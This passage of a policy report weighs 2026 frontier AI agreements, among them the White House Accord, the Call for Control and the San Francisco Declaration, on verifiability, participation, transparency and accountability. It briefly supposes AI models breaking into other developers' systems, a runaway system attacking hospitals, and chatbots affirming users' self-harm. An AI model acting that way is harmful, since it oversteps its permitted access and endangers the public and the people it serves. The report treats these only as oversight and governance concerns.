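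The Accord is also unclear about who must act. Its opening sentences are about every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but it cannot commit companies that haven't signed it. Trump signed it, yet it gives the government nothing to do. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the Accord does not name a federal agency to supervise compliance. None of the four layers has a deadline either, so a company that still had no outside auditor in 2028 could say it was working on appointing one.

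### The investment-screening test

A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) wrote the reposted essay. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can make companies agree to conditions that reduce those risks. By law, each such agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. The essay applies this standard to the Accord and concludes that the Accord leaves others to meet it.

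An agreement is effective, in the ordinary sense, if following it would reduce the risk, and the four layers might do that. Banks and hospitals use similar arrangements, and directors who see an outside auditor's report may stop a launch managers want. But the Accord doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, and as the essay points out, companies would still have the same commercial reasons to keep testing frontier capabilities. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

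An agreement is verifiable if outsiders can check whether a company has kept it, and monitorable if they can keep checking over time. The Accord does badly on both. The National Law Review lists its omissions, including auditors' qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods, reporting requirements and any duty to publish the results. The public may therefore have to rely on a company's own claim that its models passed. The Accord also sets no dates for repeat checks, which monitoring requires.

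Nor does the Accord set penalties, so the signatories face no legal consequences beyond whatever consumer-protection law provides against misleading promises.

CFIUS can insist on terms that companies dislike because they want their deals to go through. The sponsors of a declaration lack that advantage. No voluntary text is enforceable in law, so it would be unreasonable to reject them all for that reason, but a voluntary text can still be verifiable and monitorable. The six companies could have promised, without accepting any legal duty, to name their auditors by the end of 2026 and to publish a summary of every audit. It is fair to criticize the Accord for leaving out such promises, and a ministry can make the same criticism of an international declaration.

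### The case for flexible commitments

Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He sees it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions about frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). He has a point, because a more demanding text might have lost some of the six signatures.

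The best argument for flexibility is that if the government prescribed every technical safeguard, many of the rules would soon be out of date. Developers understand their models better than regulators do, and the models change quickly. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful much longer than one that specifies how to build a model. Companies could change their methods as the technology changed, and outsiders would still check whether the methods worked.

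Even a loose promise of outside checks is better than none. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that frontier companies do much of their own safety testing, so an outside evaluator adds scrutiny. Six rivals have now said publicly that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own controls, which makes it harder for any of them to argue otherwise when a legislature proposes mandatory audits.

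This is a good reason to leave the technical methods open, but it doesn't explain why the Accord sets no deadline for appointing an auditor, doesn't define independence and doesn't require the result to be disclosed to anyone. Such provisions wouldn't go out of date with the next generation of models. US state laws already combine flexibility with deadlines. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Companies write their own safety frameworks, so California leaves plenty of room for different methods, but anyone can see whether a company has published one.

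### What outsiders could verify

Whether a clause is specific enough also depends on what outsiders can check. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and audit. Their claim is more plausible for some parts of development and deployment than for others.

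Computing power is the most visible part of training a frontier model, because it requires large data centres and power supplies that are hard to hide. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes two ways to monitor these data centres. Under an agreement, inspectors could require operators of the data centres they had identified to hand over usage logs. Chips could also use cryptography to certify what they had done without revealing training details that companies and governments want to keep secret.

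With tools like these, inspectors might check individual training runs. The article imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance, and monitor, any run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. Readers of that clause would want to know which chips it covers. Developers can also spread a run across several sites, and other countries host relevant chips and cloud services, so the two governments would need those countries' cooperation too. Even a perfect log would show only how much computation a run had used, not what the finished model could do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation.

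Outside evaluators can test a model only if its developer gives them access. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the access that Anthropic has offered independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. International bodies have even less access. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and inspection powers under international law, but *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) points out that it cannot make a private company submit its model evaluations for review. Even with better access, evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, because testers may have asked the wrong questions.

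A promise to report incidents is hardest to check for near misses. A company can say so if another developer's model breaks into its systems, but probably only the developer's staff will know if a model does something alarming inside its own test environment. That makes such incidents almost impossible for outsiders to confirm, though other developers could learn a great deal from them. Protecting staff who speak up may be the most practical way to check that developers report them.

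Verification between rival powers is harder still, and better technology won't fully solve it. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* argues that no expert had calculated either number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and inspections could also be used for spying. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have required intrusive inspection.

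According to the article, AI will probably make this problem worse. More monitoring would expose more secrets, so each side would try to limit it. Those limits would leave doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement would use to demand more monitoring. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but also work out secrets from the same data, so the country under inspection would want to hand over less. The side that was ahead might refuse altogether if it thought its lead would be decisive.

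The tools for checking a complete halt don't exist yet either. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that has assessed AI risks for the US government, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States does not have the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped. This is a reason to distrust any declaration that promises a verified pause next year, and to welcome one that funds the missing tools. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. A promise to spend a stated sum on this by a stated date would pass all five questions above, provided the signatories published their spending.

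### Which vagueness can be repaired later

Diplomats can reasonably reply that fewer parties will sign a precise text, so governments can start with a loose one and tighten it as they learn more. This sometimes works, but whether governments can tighten a particular text depends on why it is vague.

Some terms are vague because nobody yet knows enough to make them precise. Nobody knows the best threshold or test for a dangerous cyber capability, for example, and an agreement that fixed either today would probably get it wrong. Signatories can leave such details open without much harm if they say who will settle them and by what date. The Accord's short list of risks is vague in this way. The words "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" leave room for dangers that nobody has thought of, which the companies could add at one of their meetings.

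Other vague wording hides a disagreement, which more research won't settle. If the negotiators of 1963 had agreed on "an appropriate number of inspections", they would have had a treaty but would still have been arguing about the number a year later. Rules for cyberspace developed roughly this way. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts that a UN group of experts spent a decade establishing that international law applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 produced eleven voluntary norms. In 2016 and 2017, the group deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war, where applying international law would have made the most difference. States reaffirmed the norms in 2021, but they are still not binding.

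Vagueness about access is the hardest to fix. If an agreement doesn't specify whether outsiders may inspect a model, or whether anyone will see the auditor's report, each signatory is free to refuse. Adding these terms later means asking companies to give up that freedom after they have already received credit for signing. Evidence can also be lost in the meantime. Signatories can agree on a better definition of an incident in 2028, but they can apply it to earlier events only if somebody kept records of them.

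The Accord is vague in all of these ways, and it mostly leaves the companies to fix this when they meet to write their own standards. It mentions a stronger remedy, that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it doesn't say who would decide when to do this, and the signatories haven't promised to support such a law.

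## Who took part and who may join

The White House Accord leaves the companies to fill its gaps at their own meetings, so its meaning will depend partly on who attends them. The same is true of many international texts on AI. A country can sign a text it had no part in writing, and a text with a hundred signatures can still lack the signature of the one company whose model causes the harm, so the signatory counts that sponsors like to cite don't show that a text is inclusive.

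### What counts as taking part

An agreement can be inclusive in one way and closed in another, so it helps to ask about each separately.

- **Drafting.** Whoever writes the first version decides what the others will argue about. Drafters can insist on a change or block one.
- **Consultation.** People who are consulted can comment, but the drafters can ignore them.
- **Joining.** An agreement may be open to everyone, to those whom the members invite, or to nobody. New members may or may not get the same say as the founders over later changes.
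- **Absence.** Some people will live with the results without having had any say. The Elders, a group of former national leaders, point to data centres that deplete water reserves in regions already short of rain, and note that such harms often fall on the most vulnerable.
- **Coverage.** The agreement may or may not include the companies and governments whose conduct it is meant to change.

Coverage is mostly about whether an agreement can work, while the other four are mostly about whether it is fair. A pact between the United States and China could cover nearly every leading developer and still be unfair to everyone else. A declaration by the other 191 members of the United Nations could be fair but would cover few leading developers.

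### How many countries are outside

In 2024, the UN's advisory body found that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives it examined, and that 118 had joined none. Most of the 118 were in the global South.

At most seven countries could have been in all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by ministers of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies. That makes the first number less damning. The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is much more informative, because the list also included broader texts such as the Bletchley Declaration.

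Both numbers are now out of date. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 had 88 supporters, far more than Bletchley, so some of the 118 have probably signed something since. But the newest texts have few supporters. At launch, the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration listed 27 different countries between them, which left 166 UN members on neither. This suggests that the gap hasn't closed, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the UN count because it covers two texts rather than seven.

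*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states set up, with the G7 summit of June 2026, where heads of state met technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. The UN panel has 40 researchers from different regions and published its first assessment on 1 July. It gives countries without AI laboratories some influence over the evidence, but none over what developers do.

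### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, and other leaders added their names. Støre told Norwegian media that they were responding to concerns from people inside AI companies, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

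Press reports give different numbers of supporters, mostly because they count different things. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are more leaders than countries because Finland supplied two and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Stanciuc's count of 21 countries may include one that joined the next day or may count Finland twice, once for each leader. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the same 20 countries and the European Union, but it mistakenly calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, although its own list includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

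France joined late. On 23 September, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* still listed it as a non-signatory, along with India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and sensibly warned readers not to treat a missing signature as opposition. France seems to have signed later that week, so whether an article correctly describes it as a signatory can depend on the article's date. At about the same time, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Emmanuel Macron met Pope Leo XIV and called for an international AI organisation to prevent a few people from controlling the best models and making decisions for all of humanity.

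The launch list is fairly diverse for its size. Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe, but Kenya, South Africa and three Gulf and Central Asian states also signed. Nobody from Latin America signed, nor did the leaders of India, Indonesia or Nigeria, so most of the people the Call is meant to protect live in countries that hadn't endorsed it.

The more serious gap is in who has joined. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, were missing at the launch, and Donald Trump's speech to the General Assembly the next day made an American signature very unlikely. China's absence is harder to interpret, because it has been promoting its own world AI organisation since 2025. Companies are also missing. The first of the Call's three demands is addressed to them, but the President of Finland has left the text open only to "leaders of other countries".

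Von der Leyen's signature partly fills this gap, because the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the Union. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should begin with powers like these. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. That seems right, but the Commission can enforce the AI Act and support a new institution at the same time. His argument would therefore be an objection to any signatory that used the Call as a reason to wait, rather than to the Call itself.

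Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said when he endorsed the text that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. The Call gives countries outside the main AI powers something specific to ask for, because it urges governments to ensure that "countries across all regions" have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. With that access, a health ministry in Nairobi could get a competent opinion on a model without relying on the company that sells it.

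### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States would not join the Call, but eight weeks later it led its own declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement, which lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten already belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and they signed at a retreat that a US under-secretary of state convened.

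The declaration's preamble refers to "aligned partners" and trusted supply chains, so it isn't presented as an agreement for everyone. The participants resolve to set up working groups. Five are proposed, on subjects ranging from security to policies that encourage innovation.

China objected to this selectiveness. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all of humanity. Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry was more diplomatic, saying that nobody should draw ideological dividing lines or form closed blocs in AI, according to Sky News Arabia. The outlet also noted that the declaration never mentions China by name.

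The State Department had already answered this charge when Pax Silica began in December 2025, saying the partnership was "not about isolating others", as quoted in LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies Central to Global AI* (2025). But it also said in the same announcement that members would protect their technology from "countries of concern", which seems difficult to do without isolating some countries.

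China is right that the group is exclusive, but that isn't a decisive objection. Countries that want to protect their ports and chip factories from a rival can't reasonably be expected to include that rival in the planning. The objection becomes much stronger if the working groups start writing standards that outsiders must meet before buying chips or selling AI services. The ten would then be making rules for countries that had no say in them, and a firm in Brazil would have as much reason to complain as one in China.

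The group lacked some countries that mattered for its own purpose. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, wasn't among the ten. Neither was the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, though it was expected to join later. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the Call for Control, which suggests that smaller powers don't see the two texts as competing. The National defends the UAE's decision to sign both, arguing that security, privacy, education and child protection need different safeguards and therefore international cooperation on several fronts.

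### The US–China dialogue

The third arrangement has two members, the United States and China. Senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September 2026, the day before the Call for Control came out. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments used different names for the dialogue, which Beijing's statement called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two presidents' agreement on military AI followed in November.

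This arrangement has the best coverage of any made in the autumn, but only the two governments can take part. Each can make laws for the developers on its own territory, so a rule they both agreed on and enforced would cover nearly all frontier models.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the two discuss. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. Other countries had little reason to demand a place on it, because they were safer if it worked and it imposed no duties on them. A channel for warning each other about AI incidents is similar, although a third country whose hospitals were under attack from a runaway system would want somebody to pass the warning on.

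In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons objected that only they were being asked to give something up, and they won an article that commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. They had this leverage because the treaty was useless without their signatures. If the United States and China agree on limits for frontier AI, they may not need anyone else's signature, since most countries have no frontier developers to restrain. Other countries would then have less bargaining power than the states without nuclear weapons had in 1967.

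### Closed drafting at the Council of Europe

A negotiation can include many states and still exclude civil society from the drafting. The 46 members of the Council of Europe negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Civil society groups attended as observers, but in January 2023 the negotiating committee moved the drafting to a smaller group that only potential parties to the treaty could attend.

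Luca Bertuzzi reported for the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for observers to be excluded from the drafting group because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to people who didn't represent countries. The observers could no longer watch the governments negotiate, but they kept their seats in the committee's plenary sessions, where they could comment on what the drafting group had produced.

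A human rights treaty protects people from their own governments, among others, so drafting it with only governments present leaves out the people it is meant to protect. There is still a reasonable argument for closed drafting. A government that tries out a concession in front of campaigners may find it in the newspapers the next day and be more reluctant to offer another. The Dumfries House Principles were also drafted in confidence.

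The effect on the text is harder to establish. An early draft from 2023 covered AI systems whether public or private bodies were responsible for them. The final version fully covers only public authorities and those acting for them. It lets each party decide how to treat other private companies, and Norway and Ukraine chose differently. The United States had pushed for this flexibility, and civil society groups had campaigned against it.

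Closing the drafting to observers probably made it harder to see which governments were asking for what while there was still time to put pressure on them at home. It probably didn't cause the change itself, because governments that wanted to spare private companies would probably have said so with observers present. The campaigners also knew about the problem before the text was final and protested publicly, without much success.

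The treaty's rules on joining also favour the states that took part in the negotiations. Those states can sign it now. Others need unanimous approval, which they can't get until the treaty enters into force. India and Brazil did not take part, so they cannot join yet even if they want to.

| Arrangement | Who wrote it | Who may join | Important absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Finland and Norway led | Leaders of any country | United States, China, companies |
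| San Francisco Declaration | United States led | Signatories so far all come from Pax Silica | China, Taiwan |
| US–China dialogue | United States and China | Nobody else | Every other country |
| Framework Convention on AI | 57 states and the European Union, with observers shut out of the drafting group | Negotiating states now, others by unanimous invitation once it is in force | China, India, Brazil |

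### Breadth against depth

Diplomats often assume that an agreement can be broad or deep but not both. Breadth is the number and variety of members. Depth is how much the agreement changes what they would otherwise have done. The usual explanation is that when everyone has to agree, the agreement can only be as deep as the least willing member will accept, and a larger group is likely to include someone less willing.

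The trade-off between size and ambition limits how ambitious an agreement can be, but an agreement can fall well short of that limit. The Call for Control had only 20 countries at its launch, yet it doesn't oblige them to do anything specific. The San Francisco Declaration is half that size and mainly records a common understanding and plans for working groups. A ministry shouldn't accept ambition as the reason for a small membership if the text is vague.

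The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that admitting states in the right order can ease the trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation. They thought the states that want the deepest cooperation should start alone and admit others later, once those states are willing to cooperate at the existing level.

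A simplified example with three countries shows why the order in which they join matters. Suppose A, B and C are negotiating how long outsiders must have to test a model before its release. A wants 90 days, B wants 60 and C wants 10, and no rule can pass or change unless every member agrees. If all three negotiate together, C can refuse anything above 10 days, so they get 10. If A and B start alone, B can refuse anything above 60, so they get 60. They then invite C to join on the condition that it accepts the 60-day rule.

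C would still prefer 10 days, but nobody is offering that any more. It can either join at 60 days or stay outside and not see the test results that members share. If it values the results enough, it joins, and all three countries test for 60 days instead of 10. C is no more cautious than before, but it can no longer hold out for a weaker rule.

In the example, C may prefer to stay outside the agreement. If C has no developers, this hardly matters, but if C is the United States or China, the agreement doesn't cover the most dangerous models. Some developers might even move to C to avoid the wait. If C does join, it can veto any later increase, so before C joins, A should try to persuade B to accept 90 days.

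Founders can make others more likely to join by putting nonmembers at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began with 24 countries and the European Economic Community. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. Its members tightened the limits over the years, and every UN member state now belongs to it. Finlay offers aviation as a model of building rules together. The Soviet Union, one of the most important states, stayed away from the 1944 Chicago conference that created the UN's aviation agency and joined the agency only in 1970. Airlines had a strong reason to follow the rules anyway, because they wanted to land in other countries.

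Pax Silica also began with a few members and then added more. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* lists seven signatories in December 2025, and India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined later. This growth fits the theory, but under the theory newcomers must also accept a demanding rule, and Pax Silica doesn't seem to have one yet.

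The main objection to starting small is that late joiners inherit rules they did not shape, and may refuse to join for that reason alone. Many countries outside Europe have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, but India has stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting. Russia also rejected the convention and campaigned for a UN treaty instead, so the founders had to redo some of their work on global cybercrime rules. The General Assembly adopted the UN treaty in December 2024.

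Late joiners sometimes have bargaining power. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The founders needed China and India because their production of the chemicals could have undone everyone else's cuts. But Sierra Leone couldn't win concessions by staying out of an agreement on frontier AI, because controlling the technology doesn't require its signature. The objection is therefore strongest for the countries with the least bargaining power, and founders who take it seriously have to offer those countries a say voluntarily. They could set a date for reviewing the rules and give newcomers an equal vote at the review.

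### A test for states and companies

A state that has to judge an agreement's participation can work through four steps:

1. Name the companies and governments whose conduct would have to change for the agreement to succeed. If they are outside, ask how the members could influence them, for example by restricting access to their markets. If the sponsors have no answer, the text may still be useful as a step towards something else, but it can't do what it promises by itself.
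2. Decide whether the text governs only its members or also makes rules for others. A small group may govern itself. If it makes rules for others, they should have had a chance to comment before the text was final.
3. Read the terms for joining. Newcomers should know what they have to accept, who decides on their application and whether they will have the same vote as the founders.
4. Name the people most likely to be harmed who had no say. Ask for a specific remedy, such as seats for them at the first review.

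An agreement passes if it covers the actors that matter, or has a believable plan for reaching them, and lets the outsiders it affects join on equal terms. An incident channel open only to two powers can pass, because it sets no rules for anyone else. An agreement fails if it sets rules for outsiders who can neither join nor comment.

A company may itself be one of the privileged participants, so it should ask whether smaller developers and independent evaluators had the same chance to comment, and whether it would accept the text if its largest rival had written it. If the answer to either question is no, the agreement may be protecting the companies that wrote it from competition. A company should also check whether the agreement covers the rivals that could undercut it.

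Some texts, such as the Call for Control, contain demands on companies that companies cannot sign up to themselves. A company that supports such a text can still announce which demands it will meet and by when, which would be worth more than a statement welcoming the text.

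## What is made public and who can hold signatories to account

A company that announces which demands it will meet, and by when, gives outsiders a standard to judge it by. Outsiders still need a way to find out what the company does and a way to respond if it falls short.

### Three kinds of transparency

An agreement can be open or closed at three stages. Transparency of negotiation lets outsiders see who is proposing what while the text can still change. Transparency of the text lets them read the final version and see who has endorsed it. Transparency of performance lets them see what the signatories do afterwards.

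Disclosing performance matters most, because a developer that published every draft of a promise and then broke it in secret would protect nobody. But the text is the easiest of the three to make public, so sponsors who call their agreement transparent often mean only that they have put the text online.

An agreement's text can change as more signatories join, so publishing it takes some care. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, covering models more powerful than any then available. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best existing model. Anyone who read only the July version would have been wrong about which models the promise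 covered. Sponsors can avoid this by dating each version and listing who accepted it.

### The Dumfries House Principles and closed drafting

In September 2026, King Charles III brought leading figures in AI together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran "further confidential discussions" and published ten principles on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names six technology companies whose people contributed. It doesn't name the participants from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy, or record who argued for what.

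There is a good case for talking in private. If an engineer admits in public that her company's safeguards are weak, competitors can use the admission in their marketing and lawyers can use it in court. In private, she can admit it and help write a better rule. Privacy also makes compromise easier, because a company that has publicly attacked a proposal will be embarrassed to accept it later. The Principles look like a compromise. According to ABP Live's *Britain's King Charles celebrates new set of 'Humane Principles for AI'*, they describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and also call prudence at the frontier common sense.

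Publishing drafts lets readers see what the drafters took out of the final text. One of the ten principles is that power must carry responsibility and should not be unaccountable. Suppose an earlier draft had specified whom the companies should answer to, and one of them had insisted on deleting that passage. The deletion would be very revealing, but outsiders can't know whether anything like it happened. Publishing a draft also lets people who weren't involved in writing it correct mistakes. Teachers, for example, might have had useful comments on the principle on education.

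Secrecy probably did little harm here, because the Principles require little of anyone. Demis Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But it is also hard to see what secrecy achieved. Candour is worth protecting if it produces commitments that companies would have refused to make in public, but none of the ten principles, as reported, requires a company to do anything by a certain date.

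The balance would change if the participants went on to write detailed rules. The King has asked for "rapid and practical implementation". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thinks engineers should put the Principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. If companies drafted those rules in private, they would be setting the standard by which everyone else was supposed to judge them.

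Sponsors can get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the conversations private and publishing a full draft before anyone endorses it. Nobody learns who said what, and outsiders get a few weeks to comment. When US government agencies make rules, they similarly publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the main ones. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, suggest similar procedures for international bodies. A ministry that did not take part in the talks should ask for this rather than for transcripts. Sponsors may object that they have no time, but the Dumfries House Principles took nearly three months, and another month for comments would have done little harm.

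### What may stay secret

Once the agreement is in place, signatories have fewer good reasons for secrecy, but some remain. Under the Seoul commitments (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), companies must be open about how they implement their promises, unless the extra risk or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society. They should still share the details they can't publish with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. This arrangement is sensible, except that each company decides for itself whether the risks of disclosure outweigh the benefits.

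Some evaluation results should stay secret. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may produce working instructions. A test of its hacking skills may find an unfixed flaw in software that millions of people use. Companies also have good reason not to describe exactly how they protect a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

Developers have much less reason to hide that a test took place, who ran it, whether the model crossed a danger threshold and how they responded. For example, a developer could announce, without helping anyone make a weapon, that its new model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons and that it had delayed the release by six weeks to add safeguards.

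Claims of commercial secrecy deserve more suspicion than claims about security, because companies can describe almost anything as commercially sensitive. One way to test such a claim is to check whether a competitor already publishes the same information. Wang and colleagues asked three questions about how companies protect their weights and found that, for each practice, at least one company had documented it publicly. The others could probably do the same without making theft easier.

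Information that the public can't have should still go to somebody outside the company. An agreement should name who will receive each kind of information that signatories may withhold.

### What accountability requires

Grant and Keohane, like Buchanan and Keohane, treat accountability as a combination of standards, information and sanctions, but they give more attention to who has the right to use them. Any agreement can therefore be assessed by asking who may demand answers, what standard they may apply, what information they have and what sanctions they can impose.

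Accountability in this sense applies after someone has acted. The paper distinguishes it from checks and balances, which stop someone from acting until others agree. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. For AI, a regulator that must approve each model before release is a check, and one that fines a company for a harmful release holds it to account. The prospect of a fine may make the company more careful, but a fine cannot undo a catastrophe, so an agreement about the most serious dangers also needs checks.

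The hardest question is who has the right to demand answers. In what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, people with power should answer to those who gave it to them, while in the participation model they should answer to those their decisions affect. The difference rarely matters in a democracy, where voters belong to both groups, but it matters a great deal for AI companies, because the public never delegated power to them. Under the delegation model, their managers would answer mainly to boards and shareholders.

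The participation model, by contrast, lets in too many people. Decisions by OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, affect everyone who buys petrol, but hardly anyone thinks drivers should take part in its meetings. Grant and Keohane suggest that "those affected" could mean the people subject to a rule in some cases and the public of a particular region in others. An AI agreement can settle this by naming who may question a signatory, which would be more useful than a general statement that companies are accountable to society.

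The paper lists seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, including supervision by states, control over funding, courts, markets and public reputation. According to the paper, accountability for standards that aren't law would probably work mainly through reputation and peer pressure. In the late 1990s, activists criticized Nike for using contractors whose staff worked in miserable conditions. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the activists could still hold it to a standard that many people shared.

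### Who can demand answers from an AI company

The table applies the four questions to six groups that might hold a developer to account.

| Who asks | Standard | Information | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliaments | The public interest, as members see it | Hearings and official documents | New laws, or refusal to approve a treaty |
| Courts | The law | Evidence that the parties must disclose | Damages and court orders |
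| Regulators | Statutes, and sometimes the company's own safety policy | Compulsory reports and investigations | Fines and bans |
| Investors and customers | Profit, reliability and reputation | Company statements, news reports and published scores | Selling shares or switching to a competitor |
| Employees | The company's promises and their own consciences | What they see at work | Reporting problems or resigning |
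| The public | Any promise the company has made | Whatever somebody else publishes | Criticism, boycotts and votes |

Parliaments can make laws, but they answer to their own voters. Grant and Keohane warn that relying on parliaments could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries are generally more democratic. A parliament in a country without frontier developers can invite a foreign chief executive to a hearing but usually can't make them attend.

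Courts and regulators have the strongest sanctions, and they mostly use them without reference to voluntary commitments. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes this case and the growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides.

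In the United States, a voluntary promise may have some legal force through consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission that enforces it has treated broken promises to consumers as deception. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. The company settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises outside testing of every model and then sells an untested one may have deceived its customers.

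This argument works best for specific claims about what a company does. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and would matter to their decisions. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with emails may not care what its developer said at a summit in Seoul. A company that says it "believes" in testing has claimed very little. It will also be harder to accuse a company of deception if it openly withdraws a promise before acting against it. Consumers can't sue under the federal act, but many states have similar laws that let them. A government that wants a company's promise to have legal force in the United States should therefore ask the company to repeat it, in specific terms, to its customers.

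California's frontier AI law goes further, setting fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives some force to documents that began as voluntary promises, but it may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

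Employees often know the most about a company's conduct but have the least protection if they report it. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company.

### What companies delivered after Seoul

In the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Outsiders could easily check this, and several groups did.

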